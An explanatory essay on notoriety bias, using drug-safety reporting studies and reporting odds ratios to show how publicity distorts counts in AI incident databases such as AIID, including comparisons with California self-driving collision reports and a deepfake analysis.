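# Notoriety bias in AI incident databases: what drug-safety reporting teaches about counting AI harms

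## How publicity changes a count of reported harms

Notoriety bias occurs when publicity about a harm changes how often people report it, whether or not the harm has become more common. The term comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. A regulator's warning or a series of television stories can prompt many reports of one side effect, and a reader who looks only at the totals may conclude that the drug has become more dangerous. Public AI incident databases draw mostly on the news, so readers may make the same mistake with their totals.

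### Why regulators collect reports that give no rate

Clinical trials are small, and their participants are carefully selected. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* that trials of antidepressants in young people tend to exclude patients who have other illnesses, take other medicines or are at higher risk of suicide, and that the trials' size limits what they can detect. If a drug harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people has less than a one-in-five chance of including even one case, while there will be about a hundred cases among a million users.

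Regulators therefore also rely on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send to a safety database when they suspect a side effect, without systematic follow-up of everyone who took the drug. In the United States, doctors and patients can report voluntarily to the manufacturer, which must pass the reports on, or directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to Suranjan De's 2022 slides for the agency, *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. Lakhan (2026) analyzed over 32 million reports in the agency's current system in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*.

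Most side effects never reach a drug-safety database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, a figure cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives the middle half of the estimates as 82% to 98%. Across that range, 2% to 18% of side effects are reported, so one drug could draw nine times as many reports as another that does the same amount of harm.

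Even severe drug reactions are not always reported. Canada's monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, whereas one Australian center had filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Both figures come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Some reactions go unreported for mundane reasons. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, found that about a third of health professionals there did not know how to report.

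Even a complete file of reports would not give a rate of harm, because it would leave out everyone who took the drug safely. The FDA warns users of its public dashboard that they cannot use the reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs. Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use that could have led to harm. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, had no patient numbers for the five drugs they studied, so they used the quantity of powder that the manufacturer had shipped. Reports on one of the five, the osteoporosis drug eldecalcitol, rose about a year after launch, though the drug may have been just as safe as before. Matsuda and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to a jump in prescriptions after the authorities lifted a rule that had limited each prescription to two weeks' supply.

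### What publicity adds

Under-reported harms can still be compared from year to year if the share of cases reported stays the same. If a database records 6% of cases in both years, twice as many reports means twice as many cases. Notoriety bias arises when publicity changes the share of cases reported.

*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (Ravindra Reddy, Viswam and colleagues, 2019) defines notoriety bias as a selection bias in which a case is more likely to enter the database when the patient took something that people already know or suspect to cause the harm. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name "stimulated reporting" and lists media attention and regulatory warnings among the triggers. Reports can multiply after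 a prominent publication even if nobody has yet established that the drug causes the harm. The 2024 paper gives the example of heart failure and the DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, but adds that later studies have played down the importance of the bias for detecting new side effects.

The Weber effect, named after J. C. P. Weber's work in 1984, produces a similar rise and fall in reports, but it follows the drug's launch. Reports typically peak one to two years after a drug reaches the market and then decline. The pattern is far from universal. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy. In Japan, three of the five drugs in Matsuda's study peaked within six months, perhaps because company representatives there regularly visit hospitals during that period to ask about side effects. A jump in a drug's ninth year, a month after a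 warning, can hardly be a Weber effect, but when the warning comes in the second year, its effect is hard to distinguish from the Weber effect. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared German spontaneous reports with a study of hospital emergency departments and found that the spontaneous reports often concerned drugs that were new to the market or in the media.

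Reporting also changes for reasons other than publicity about a drug. German reports on ADHD drugs rose between 2017 and 2018 and fell between 2021 and 2022. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* says the rise was probably due to a new law that had changed which non-serious cases companies had to forward, and that the fall may have occurred because people were giving priority to reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

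Reports prompted by publicity can still be accurate. A doctor who reads that a drug can damage heart valves may reconsider a patient seen last year, and after a French alert about the Parkinson's drug pergolide, some of the new reports described damage from before the alert. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that more reports may reflect what health professionals have learned. The extra reports help a regulator who wants to know whether a reaction exists at all, because the file now holds more of the real cases. But they distort comparisons between the months before and after the alert, or between the drug in the headlines and a rival that nobody has written about.

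Publicity can change what people feel as well as what they report, because patients who expect a symptom are more likely to notice or develop it (the nocebo effect). New Zealand's monitoring center received an average of 6 reports a month about a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in the five months before any coverage, and about 79 a month during four months of television stories, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. Some of those patients may have had real symptoms brought on by the coverage. If so, the harm rose along with the reporting, and notoriety bias accounts for only part of the increase. A news story will not cause a self-driving car to crash, but coverage might increase some other AI harms, for example by teaching someone to run a deepfake scam.

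### The reporting odds ratio

Lacking the number of users, analysts compare reports with other reports. They look for disproportionality: a harm that makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, or ROR. Let *a* be the number of reports on the drug that mention the event and *b* the number that mention anything else, and let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for all other drugs in the database. Then

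ROR = (a/b) / (c/d).

An ROR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of the drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. Under the common rule that Cutroneo and colleagues describe, a drug-event pair deserves a closer look when it has at least three reports and the lower end of the ROR's 95% confidence interval is above 1.

Suppose that, before any alert, the database holds 10 reports of the event and 990 reports of other events for an invented drug D. For all other drugs combined, it holds 500 reports of the event and 98,500 of other events. The odds are about 0.0101 for D and 0.0051 for the rest, so the ROR is about 2. The scenarios that follow vary how publicity affects the reports, while the rate at which each drug harms people stays the same.

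| Effect of the publicity | a | b | c | d | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 990 | 500 | 98,500 | 2.0 |
| Triples reports of the event for D alone | 30 | 990 | 500 | 98,500 | 6.0 |
| Triples reports of the event for every drug | 30 | 990 | 1,500 | 98,500 | 2.0 |
| Triples reports of the event for every drug except D | 10 | 990 | 1,500 | 98,500 | 0.7 |
| Triples reports of every kind for D | 30 | 2,970 | 500 | 98,500 | 2.0 |

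When the publicity concerns D and this one event, the ROR triples. The estimate also looks more certain: the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7 before the alert and from about 4.1 to 8.7 after it, because the formula counts each extra report as new evidence. When the publicity lifts reports of the event equally for every drug, the ROR returns to 2, even though reports of the event across the whole database have risen from 510 to 1,530. Publicity that affects all drugs equally therefore inflates a raw count but cancels out of the ratio. If the publicity raises reports of the event for D's competitors but not for D, D looks almost protective. This matters in practice because attention to one drug can spill over to related drugs, as Cutroneo and colleagues note of the cholesterol-lowering statins after one of them, cerivastatin, was withdrawn.

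Even without publicity, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) cannot replace a rate. Researchers who compared these ratios with relative risks from epidemiological studies found moderate to weak correlations, and Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratios to rank drugs by safety.

### Four factors behind a count

Any count of recorded harms is the product of four numbers:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate per unit of exposure × capture probability × entries per event.

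Exposure might be doses taken or miles driven. The capture probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database, and the last factor is the average number of entries per recorded event. Notoriety bias is a change that publicity causes in the capture probability.

Suppose people use a product a million times a year and it does harm once in 10,000 uses, causing 100 harmful events. If the database captures 10% of them and gives each one entry, the count for the year is 10. The next year, use doubles to two million at the same harm rate, so there are 200 events. The product has also been in the news, and the database now captures 15% of events. The count triples to 30, even though the product is no more dangerous per use.

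The total harm did double, which matters to anyone who cares about the number of victims. But a reader who took the tripled count as a measure of total harm would overstate the growth, and one who took it as a measure of danger per use would see an increase where there was none. The change in the harm rate is the change in the count divided by the changes in the other three factors: 3 / (2 × 1.5 × 1) = 1, meaning the rate stayed the same. Without a figure for capture, the same data would also fit a harm rate that rose by half under steady reporting.

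The fourth factor rises above one when several reports describe the same case and falls below one when a single entry covers many cases. Both the FDA and Cutroneo and colleagues warn of duplicates in the American files. The identity also requires each entry to stand for a harm that happened and that the product caused, which the FDA says a report does not establish. A database that accepts allegations needs a further term for the ones that turn out to be wrong.

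### Attention and the AI collections

Most counts of AI incidents (events in which an AI system leads to harm) come from two public collections. Volunteers submit incidents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly from news reports, and editors check them. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, searches world news automatically. It also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet.

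The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law requires anyone to report incidents, so the database relies on those with "sufficient notoriety" to appear in the popular or research press. It says readers should treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also acknowledges that the monitor's entries are probably a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur worldwide.

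Researchers have already separated AI incident counts into much the same factors as the identity. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw counts mix exposure, harm per unit of exposure and the propensity to report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three. The number of entries per event also affects AI counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories that described no single case, three individual cases remained.

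No published study appears to apply the drug-safety term "notoriety bias" to AIID or AIM. Abraham and colleagues write of "media amplification", and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) refers more broadly to a sampling bias that strongly affects AIID's statistics. The nearest equivalent is "attention bias", in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents that uses AIID as one input to an incident index. Notoriety bias affects reports of a particular harm from a particular product, as in the table row where only D's reports of the event triple. Attention bias, as the insurance paper uses the term, comes from public interest in AI as a whole. If that interest raised every kind of report by the same factor, shares and ratios within a database would not change, and only the totals would be misleading.

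Interest in AI has grown along with its use, however, so exposure and capture tend to rise together, and a rising count cannot show which of them caused the rise. The insurance paper also describes an opposite effect, in which capture falls as AI systems become routine and each failure becomes less newsworthy. The paper suggests that this growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of attention. If so, AIID's count has been rising more slowly than the harm.

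## Drug alerts that raised reports, and alerts that did not

Much later work on notoriety bias starts from a 2007 study by researchers at the University of Bordeaux. They compared reports in France's national pharmacovigilance database before and after each of four safety alerts from the early 2000s. Three alerts linked the Parkinson's drug pergolide to heart-valve disease, the immune-suppressing drug infliximab to tuberculosis, and the newer, atypical antipsychotics to stroke. The fourth was the withdrawal of cerivastatin in August 2001 over rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. For that alert, the researchers also followed the other statins, which stayed on sale.

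| Drug and harm | Reports before | Reports after | ROR before (95% interval) | ROR after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pergolide, heart-valve disease | 0 | 63 | – | 9,400 (4,300–20,000) |
| Other statins, muscle breakdown | 25 | 63 | 5.8 (3.8–9.0) | 9.4 (7.0–13.0) |
| Atypical antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 (0.01–0.63) | 1.10 (0.70–1.90) |
| Infliximab, tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 (130–18,000) | 430 (110–1,700) |

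Pergolide's ROR could reach 9,400 because hardly anyone reported valve disease with other drugs. Five of the 63 cases had occurred before the alert, so it affected only their reporting. The other 58 are harder to classify. Doctors may have found valve damage in some of those patients only because the alert prompted them to look, in which case it affected diagnosis as well as reporting.

About 280 cases involving cerivastatin itself arrived after its withdrawal, so growing use cannot explain them. Reports of muscle breakdown also rose for the other statins. Doctors who read that one statin can destroy muscle have good reason to suspect the others, which work the same way. Some patients presumably switched from cerivastatin to another statin, which would increase the number of reports but not necessarily the ROR. The two intervals for the ROR overlap, so the rise in the ROR is less certain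 than the rise in the number of reports.

For the antipsychotics, the reports filed after the alert were better evidence than the one filed before it, even if publicity prompted them. The single earlier report gave an ROR of 0.10, which wrongly suggested that the drugs protected people from stroke. Trials of one of them, olanzapine, in people with dementia had already found more cerebrovascular events, the group of conditions that includes stroke. The 16 later reports raised the ROR to about 1. When the researchers excluded cases involving anticoagulants, it rose to 2.0, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.4, which is high enough to warrant a closer look under the usual rule.

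The Bordeaux researchers concluded that disproportionality increases after a safety alert, but infliximab's ROR for tuberculosis fell by more than two-thirds even as reports rose from two to seven. This can happen if reports of the drug's other side effects grow faster, or if tuberculosis reports for other drugs increase. With so few cases and such wide intervals, the true ratio could have either fallen or risen.

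In *Notoriety bias in a database of spontaneous reports* (2014), Boissieu, Kanagaratnam and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum bias for another notorious pair: bisphosphonates, which strengthen bone, and the death of jawbone tissue. Of 148 cases in the French database, 143 involved a bisphosphonate, and the ROR was 3,448. The researchers then made the most pessimistic assumption they could, that the bisphosphonate was not to blame in any case where the report mentioned another drug-related risk factor. The ROR dropped to 87, with an interval of 63 to 121. On that assumption, publicity accounts for nearly all of the ratio's size, but the association is still far above the threshold for a signal.

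### Real alerts and sham alerts

Four alerts are too few to show how often alerts raise reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert, such as a recall, a letter to doctors or a label change. The researchers counted reports in the agency's database over the two quarters before and after each alert, and then over the four quarters before and after. Because reports on a drug often rise without an alert, they also measured the change around a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one, for each drug with a long enough history. They did the same for each drug paired with the harm its alert had named. If alerts stimulate reporting, reports should rise more around the real dates than around the sham ones.

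| Reports counted | Number compared | Median change, real alert | Median change, sham alert | Rises of 50% or more, real | Rises of 50% or more, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports on the drug, two quarters | 43 | +1% | +9% | 7 | 7 |
| All reports on the drug, four quarters | 43 | +5% | +30% | 12 | 12 |
| Harm named in the alert, two quarters | 61 | −3% | 0% | 10 | 14 |
| Harm named in the alert, four quarters | 61 | −4.8% | +59.3% | 17 | 33 |

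They did not. Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant, and it ran in the opposite direction, with reports of the harm the FDA had warned about rising much more around the sham date than around the real alert date.

The choice of sham date probably explains part of that result. In the four-quarter comparison, the year after the sham alert is also the year before the real one. Regulators often issue an alert because reports of a harm have been increasing, and that increase would appear as a rise after the sham alert and also raise the baseline for the real one. Changes in drug use may also contribute. Use of a new drug is often still growing at the sham date, and the real alert may then discourage prescribing. Hoffman and colleagues had no figures on use, so a flat count after an alert could hide a rise in reports per patient.

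The American comparison also required each drug-harm pair to have at least five reports in the quarter just before the alert. The French data on pergolide, infliximab and the antipsychotics would not have qualified, since they held zero, two and one reports in total, respectively. The rule therefore excluded harms that almost nobody had been reporting, where an alert has the most room to raise the count. The company AdverseEvents paid for the study, and all five authors declared a financial interest in it.

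Ravindra Reddy and colleagues also found little change on average. Among 31 drugs with an FDA alert or label change, reports rose for 11 and fell or stayed level for 20. The ROR rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17. Neither overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.33 for the number of reports and 0.95 for the ROR). They noted that a few of the alerts had a strong and immediate impact, but concluded that over-reporting due to notoriety bias "does not exist" in the FDA's database.

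Their data are compatible with a few very large effects. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which orders the 31 changes by size and adds up the ranks of the increases. The largest change gets rank 31 whether a drug gained a hundred reports or twenty thousand. Suppose publicity multiplied the reports on three drugs twentyfold, giving them the top three ranks, while the increases and decreases among the other 28 balanced out. The ranks of the increases would then sum to 293, against 248 if publicity had no effect, and the p-value would be about 0.38. Hoffman and colleagues reported medians, which are just as insensitive to a few extreme cases, and they did find clear stimulated reporting for some drugs.

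The American studies suggest that a typical alert has little effect on the number of reports, while the French cases show how large the effect of a particular alert can be. Hoffman and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found an effect had mostly examined a single drug or drug class. Researchers may well have chosen those drugs because someone had already noticed a surge in reports.

Large effects also occur in the FDA's database. Pancreatitis first stood out among reports on the diabetes drug exenatide in the last quarter of 2007, when the FDA issued its first alert about pancreatitis with the drug, though exenatide had been on sale since 2005. More recently, *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* found panic attacks in 6.7 of every 10,000 reports on the diabetes and obesity drug semaglutide in 2018–2022 and in 42.0 in 2023–2024, a period that included a safety review by the European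 Medicines Agency. The odds that a report mentioned panic attacks rose about sixfold for semaglutide and threefold for dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, but showed no clear change for empagliflozin, a diabetes drug of a different class. A general rise in reports of panic attacks across all drugs should have affected empagliflozin too.

Publicity may not explain all of such an increase. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, which covers a wider range of psychiatric reports, found a larger signal for suicidal thoughts when only reports from health professionals were included.

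### Quiet labels and television

Alerts differ in how many people hear of them, and Hoffman and colleagues had no data on media coverage. Labels are among the least publicized warnings. The European Union prints a black triangle in the product information of medicines under "additional monitoring" to encourage patients and professionals to report side effects. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) followed 11 substances for a year before and a year after they joined the list, adjusting for the number of patients exposed. None showed an immediate jump in reports. Reports rose gradually for two, by 10% and 13% a month, and declined for three. The 13% rise was for Xgeva, a brand of denosumab for cancer patients. Reports on Prolia, a denosumab brand without the triangle, did not change. The label may work slowly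 because packs already in circulation don't carry it.

Television can raise reports much faster. In March 2007, about two million people in the Netherlands watched an episode of the consumer program *Radar* that questioned the preventive use of statins. A second broadcast three weeks later told viewers where to report side effects. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2009) found 30 patient reports on statins in the four months before March and 251 in the four months that followed. Over the same months, patient reports on all other drugs rose from 303 to 353. Reports from health professionals showed no comparable peak.

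Most complaints about statins increased together, so their RORs followed much the same pattern in both periods (correlation 0.83). The exceptions were muscle pain, which rose from 34% to 44% of patients' statin reports, and joint pain, which rose from 10% to 19%. The program had also named memory problems, muscle weakness, impotence, depression, and liver and kidney disorders, but none of these made up a significantly larger share of reports than before.

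For some of these reactions, there are too few reports to rule out an effect. Memory problems appeared in four reports before the broadcast and 16 after it, which gives an adjusted odds ratio of 2.8 with an interval from 0.9 to 8.5. Liver disorders became a smaller share of reports, but the rate of these reports still rose, with six in four months compared with six in the previous 47 months. A viewer can connect an aching shoulder with a pill, but often needs a blood test to detect a liver problem.

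About 70,000 people in New Zealand were taking the thyroid drug Eltroxin around the time its formulation changed. By early August 2008, the national monitoring center had received 462 reports on it, according to bpac, a New Zealand publisher of prescribing advice. The center received 43 of them in the eight months before newspapers and television took up the story in mid-June, and 419 in the seven weeks after.

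The effect weakened as coverage went on. In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories about Eltroxin. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 around the first story and from 6 to 18.5 around the second. Around the third it rose from 12 to 15.5, a difference that chance could explain. Perhaps most of the people inclined to report had already done so.

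### Why the newest drug can look worst

Publicity can distort a comparison between two drugs even when it affects both equally. In May 2003 a British television program covered the risk of suicide among people taking antidepressants. *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance* (Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues, 2009) compared British reports on escitalopram, which had been on sale for only a few months, with reports on five older antidepressants. The table shows how many reports described a suicide.

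| Period | Escitalopram | Five older drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 1 of 89 (1.1%) | 122 of 24,226 (0.5%) |
| After the program | 3 of 192 (1.6%) | 24 of 971 (2.5%) |
| All reports | 4 of 281 (1.4%) | 146 of 25,197 (0.6%) |

Escitalopram looked more than twice as bad as its rivals in the cumulative figures because a much larger share of its reports came after the broadcast. About 68% dated from the months after the program, compared with less than 4% for the older drugs, whose many reports from earlier, quieter years diluted the surge. After the broadcast, suicide made up a smaller share of escitalopram's reports than of its rivals' reports. Its share had been higher before the broadcast, but that difference rests on a single case.

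Suppose suicide had made up 0.5% of every drug's reports before the broadcast and 2.5% afterward. Given the number of reports in each period, its cumulative share would have been 1.9% for escitalopram and 0.6% for the older drugs. An AI chatbot launched after a wave of stories about self-harm could look worse than an older one for the same reason, so a fair comparison would cover the same months for both.

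### How a known problem hides a new one

Reports of a well-known side effect can also make it harder to notice the same effect in a new drug, a problem called competition bias or masking. If the rest of the database contains many reports of bleeding, a new drug needs more of them to stand out. In *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010) imagined a new drug with 50 reports in the French database. Nine of those reports would have needed to mention bleeding to trigger a signal on a measure closely related to the ROR. Once the researchers removed reports on drugs already known to cause bleeding, four were enough. The number fell from five to three for stroke, and changed little or not at all for headache, hepatitis and three other conditions.

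In an AI database, many reports of a failure in an old product could likewise keep the same failure in a new product from standing out.

Publicity makes masking worse when it adds reports of harms that people already know about. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis by two FDA officials, who found that lawsuit-related reports peaked after highly publicized regulatory actions. Lawsuit-related reports made up 65% of the nearly 28,000 reports on the digestive drug metoclopramide. Across all drugs, the officials identified some 209,000 signals, about 4% of which appeared only when they excluded lawsuit-related reports.

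A large increase in exposure can also mask signals. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found that after billions of vaccinations, reports on COVID-19 vaccines made up 49% of what the World Health Organization's database received in 2021. Across that database and those of the FDA and Japan, headache was flagged as a signal for 221 drugs with the vaccine reports included and for 387 without them. The FDA's drug database was largely unaffected because the United States collects vaccine reports in a separate system.

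## Self-driving cars and deepfakes in the AI Incident Database

A suspected drug reaction can enter a safety database after one doctor or patient fills in a form. An AI incident usually enters AIID only after someone recognizes that AI was involved, a journalist covers the event, someone submits the story, and an editor accepts it. The capture probability is the product of the chances at these four steps, so modest changes compound. If each chance were 50%, AIID would record about 6% of incidents. If publicity raised each chance to 60%, AIID would record about 13%.

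### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can see that a car with nobody at the wheel is driving itself, but a person who loses money after watching a fake video of a celebrity may never learn that software generated it. Even when the victim finds out, the tool often remains unknown. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME, reports that more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unidentified developer. News about deepfakes should help victims and police recognize more of them, but it may also lead people to blame AI for a video that someone edited by hand. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn editors that a detection tool's result may not be enough to call something AI-generated.

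The AI Incident Database relies on events gaining "sufficient notoriety", which depends largely on what journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. Search engines also shaped the original collection, for which a research assistant ran Google searches based on an existing list of links and opened promising results from the first three pages.

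Paeth, Atherton and colleagues noted in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that 96 named submitters had supplied more than 3,300 reports to the database. With so few submitters, one person's interest in robotaxis or deepfakes could noticeably change the mix of incidents.

Editors then check that the story describes a specific event, that AI helped cause it, and that it led to harm or near harm. They also group stories about the same event under one incident, so weeks of headlines about a crash add reports, but they add incidents only if the coverage brings other events to light. AIID's self-driving incidents have about 7.5 news reports each, and its deepfake incidents about 3.8.

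Editors also search for incidents. AIID added 109 incidents from February to April 2026. Some came from concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news for events the database had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These incidents included fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024, so the count for 2024 rose long after the year ended.

Publicity prompted a later search, described in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, the editor worked backward through local coverage to find earlier cases. The French pergolide alert brought in older cases in a similar way. Atherton cautions that neither this cluster nor a cluster of self-driving incidents in the same batch measures how often harm occurred.

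### A count that grows by half each year

Booth reported that incidents in AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Atherton added that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach AIID.

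Measuring the growth from 2022 probably makes it look steeper than it was. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that AIID took in fewer reports that year and attributed the dip to limited data collection, not to a decline in incidents. Counts for recent years are also too low, because editors are still adding events from those years. Our World in Data, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), warns that AIID's figures for past years keep changing, and the 2025 total will probably grow too.

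The trend also differs by type of harm. Booth found that reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. If greater interest in AI had made every type of harm equally more likely to be reported, it would have tended to raise all of these counts. Either the harms moved in different directions or attention shifted from some to others. Telling which requires a count that does not depend on the news, and California has one for self-driving cars.

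### Comparing AIID with California's collision reports

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles they drive. Abraham, McGregor and their colleagues compared the DMV's collision reports with AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

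| | AIID self-driving incidents | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news | Companies, by law |
| What counts | Harm or near harm, including from Teslas under human supervision | Collisions during autonomous-vehicle testing |
| Where | Any location | California |
| Monthly count | 0–4 | 0–22 |
| Shifts in the average | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

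The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with AIID running two months behind, and this was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six risk phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources' phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

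Both results partly reflect how few incidents AIID records. Suppose AIID captured a random 8% of California's collisions, regardless of publicity, and collisions averaged about nine a month with a standard deviation of five. The correlation would still be only about 0.44. The observed correlation has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so small numbers explain much of the weak match but probably not all of it.

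Kappa also could not have exceeded 0.4, even if the sources had agreed in every month they could. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules assigned those months to a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which never applied to the DMV data. The sources could therefore agree in only 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The 85-month count doesn't match the dates Abraham and colleagues give for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, which span 74 months. A period of 85 months starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026. Their analysis of Cruise, a robotaxi company, appears to start in January 2019, because it places October 2023 at position 57, counting from zero. If the main comparison also continued into 2026, it included 11 months after the AIID data ended. Treating those as months without incidents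 would have distorted the match.

The sources also cover different events. AIID's 75 incidents include cases involving Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, crashes outside California, and a wildfire case that implicated the navigation app Waze. AIID can also combine many crashes in one entry. Paeth and colleagues cite one about a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The DMV, meanwhile, receives reports of minor collisions that few newspapers would cover.

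These results are good evidence against using AIID's monthly count to track collisions, but they do not show that publicity changed what AIID captured. AIID's count would also match the DMV's poorly if the press always covered the same small share of crashes, the dramatic ones. To test for notoriety bias directly, researchers could look up each California collision in AIID and check whether the share found there rises after a burst of coverage.

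Dividing incidents by miles driven also leaves it unclear whether self-driving cars became more dangerous. From December 2020 to November 2024, AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents while companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over time while the raw count stayed flat, and Abraham and colleagues infer that growing use rather than growing danger drove the count. But the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from many places by miles driven in California alone. AIID may also have recorded a smaller share of incidents over time, since self-driving cars take up a shrinking share of AI news.

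Whether AIID's self-driving trend is flat or rising depends on the statistical method. Over the full period, a straight-line fit shows almost no change (p = 0.775), while a regression designed for counts shows a 44% increase about every three years (p = 0.007).

### What happened after Cruise stopped

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. The collisions Cruise reported to the DMV fell from six to eight a month to nearly zero. But AIID's self-driving count averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

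The rise in recorded incidents is well within what chance could produce (adjusted p = 0.705), so it is not clear evidence of notoriety bias, even though it came with less driving. One standard deviation is about 0.87 incidents a month, so the difference amounts to roughly two extra incidents in half a year.

The comparison is also between one company's collisions and AIID's incidents for all companies, including Waymo and Tesla, which were still operating. Further articles about the dragging would have been filed under the existing incident. Journalists may have begun looking harder for other robotaxi failures, which would be notoriety bias, or there may have been a few more failures to cover.

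Abraham and colleagues examined 17 events in the same way, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. They expected nine to raise AIID's count, but it rose after only three and fell after four. None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the count fell by 0.68 standard deviations. Uber suspended testing within nine days, so exposure fell as publicity grew. The study had no sham dates to show how much the count normally varies.

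Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading individual AIID entries than by running statistics on the count. From the entries alone, they picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and the dragging in October 2023 as signs that testing in California had expanded or contracted. But they already knew the industry's history, so a fairer test would ask experts to identify changes they did not know about.

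### Deepfakes and Google searches

No agency counts deepfake incidents, so Abraham and colleagues used indirect measures of both exposure and attention. They studied 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The incidents averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025.

For attention, they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". For exposure, they used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They added up the stars of eight tools for swapping faces or cloning voices, with each star losing half its weight every two years. The regression was

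log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure).

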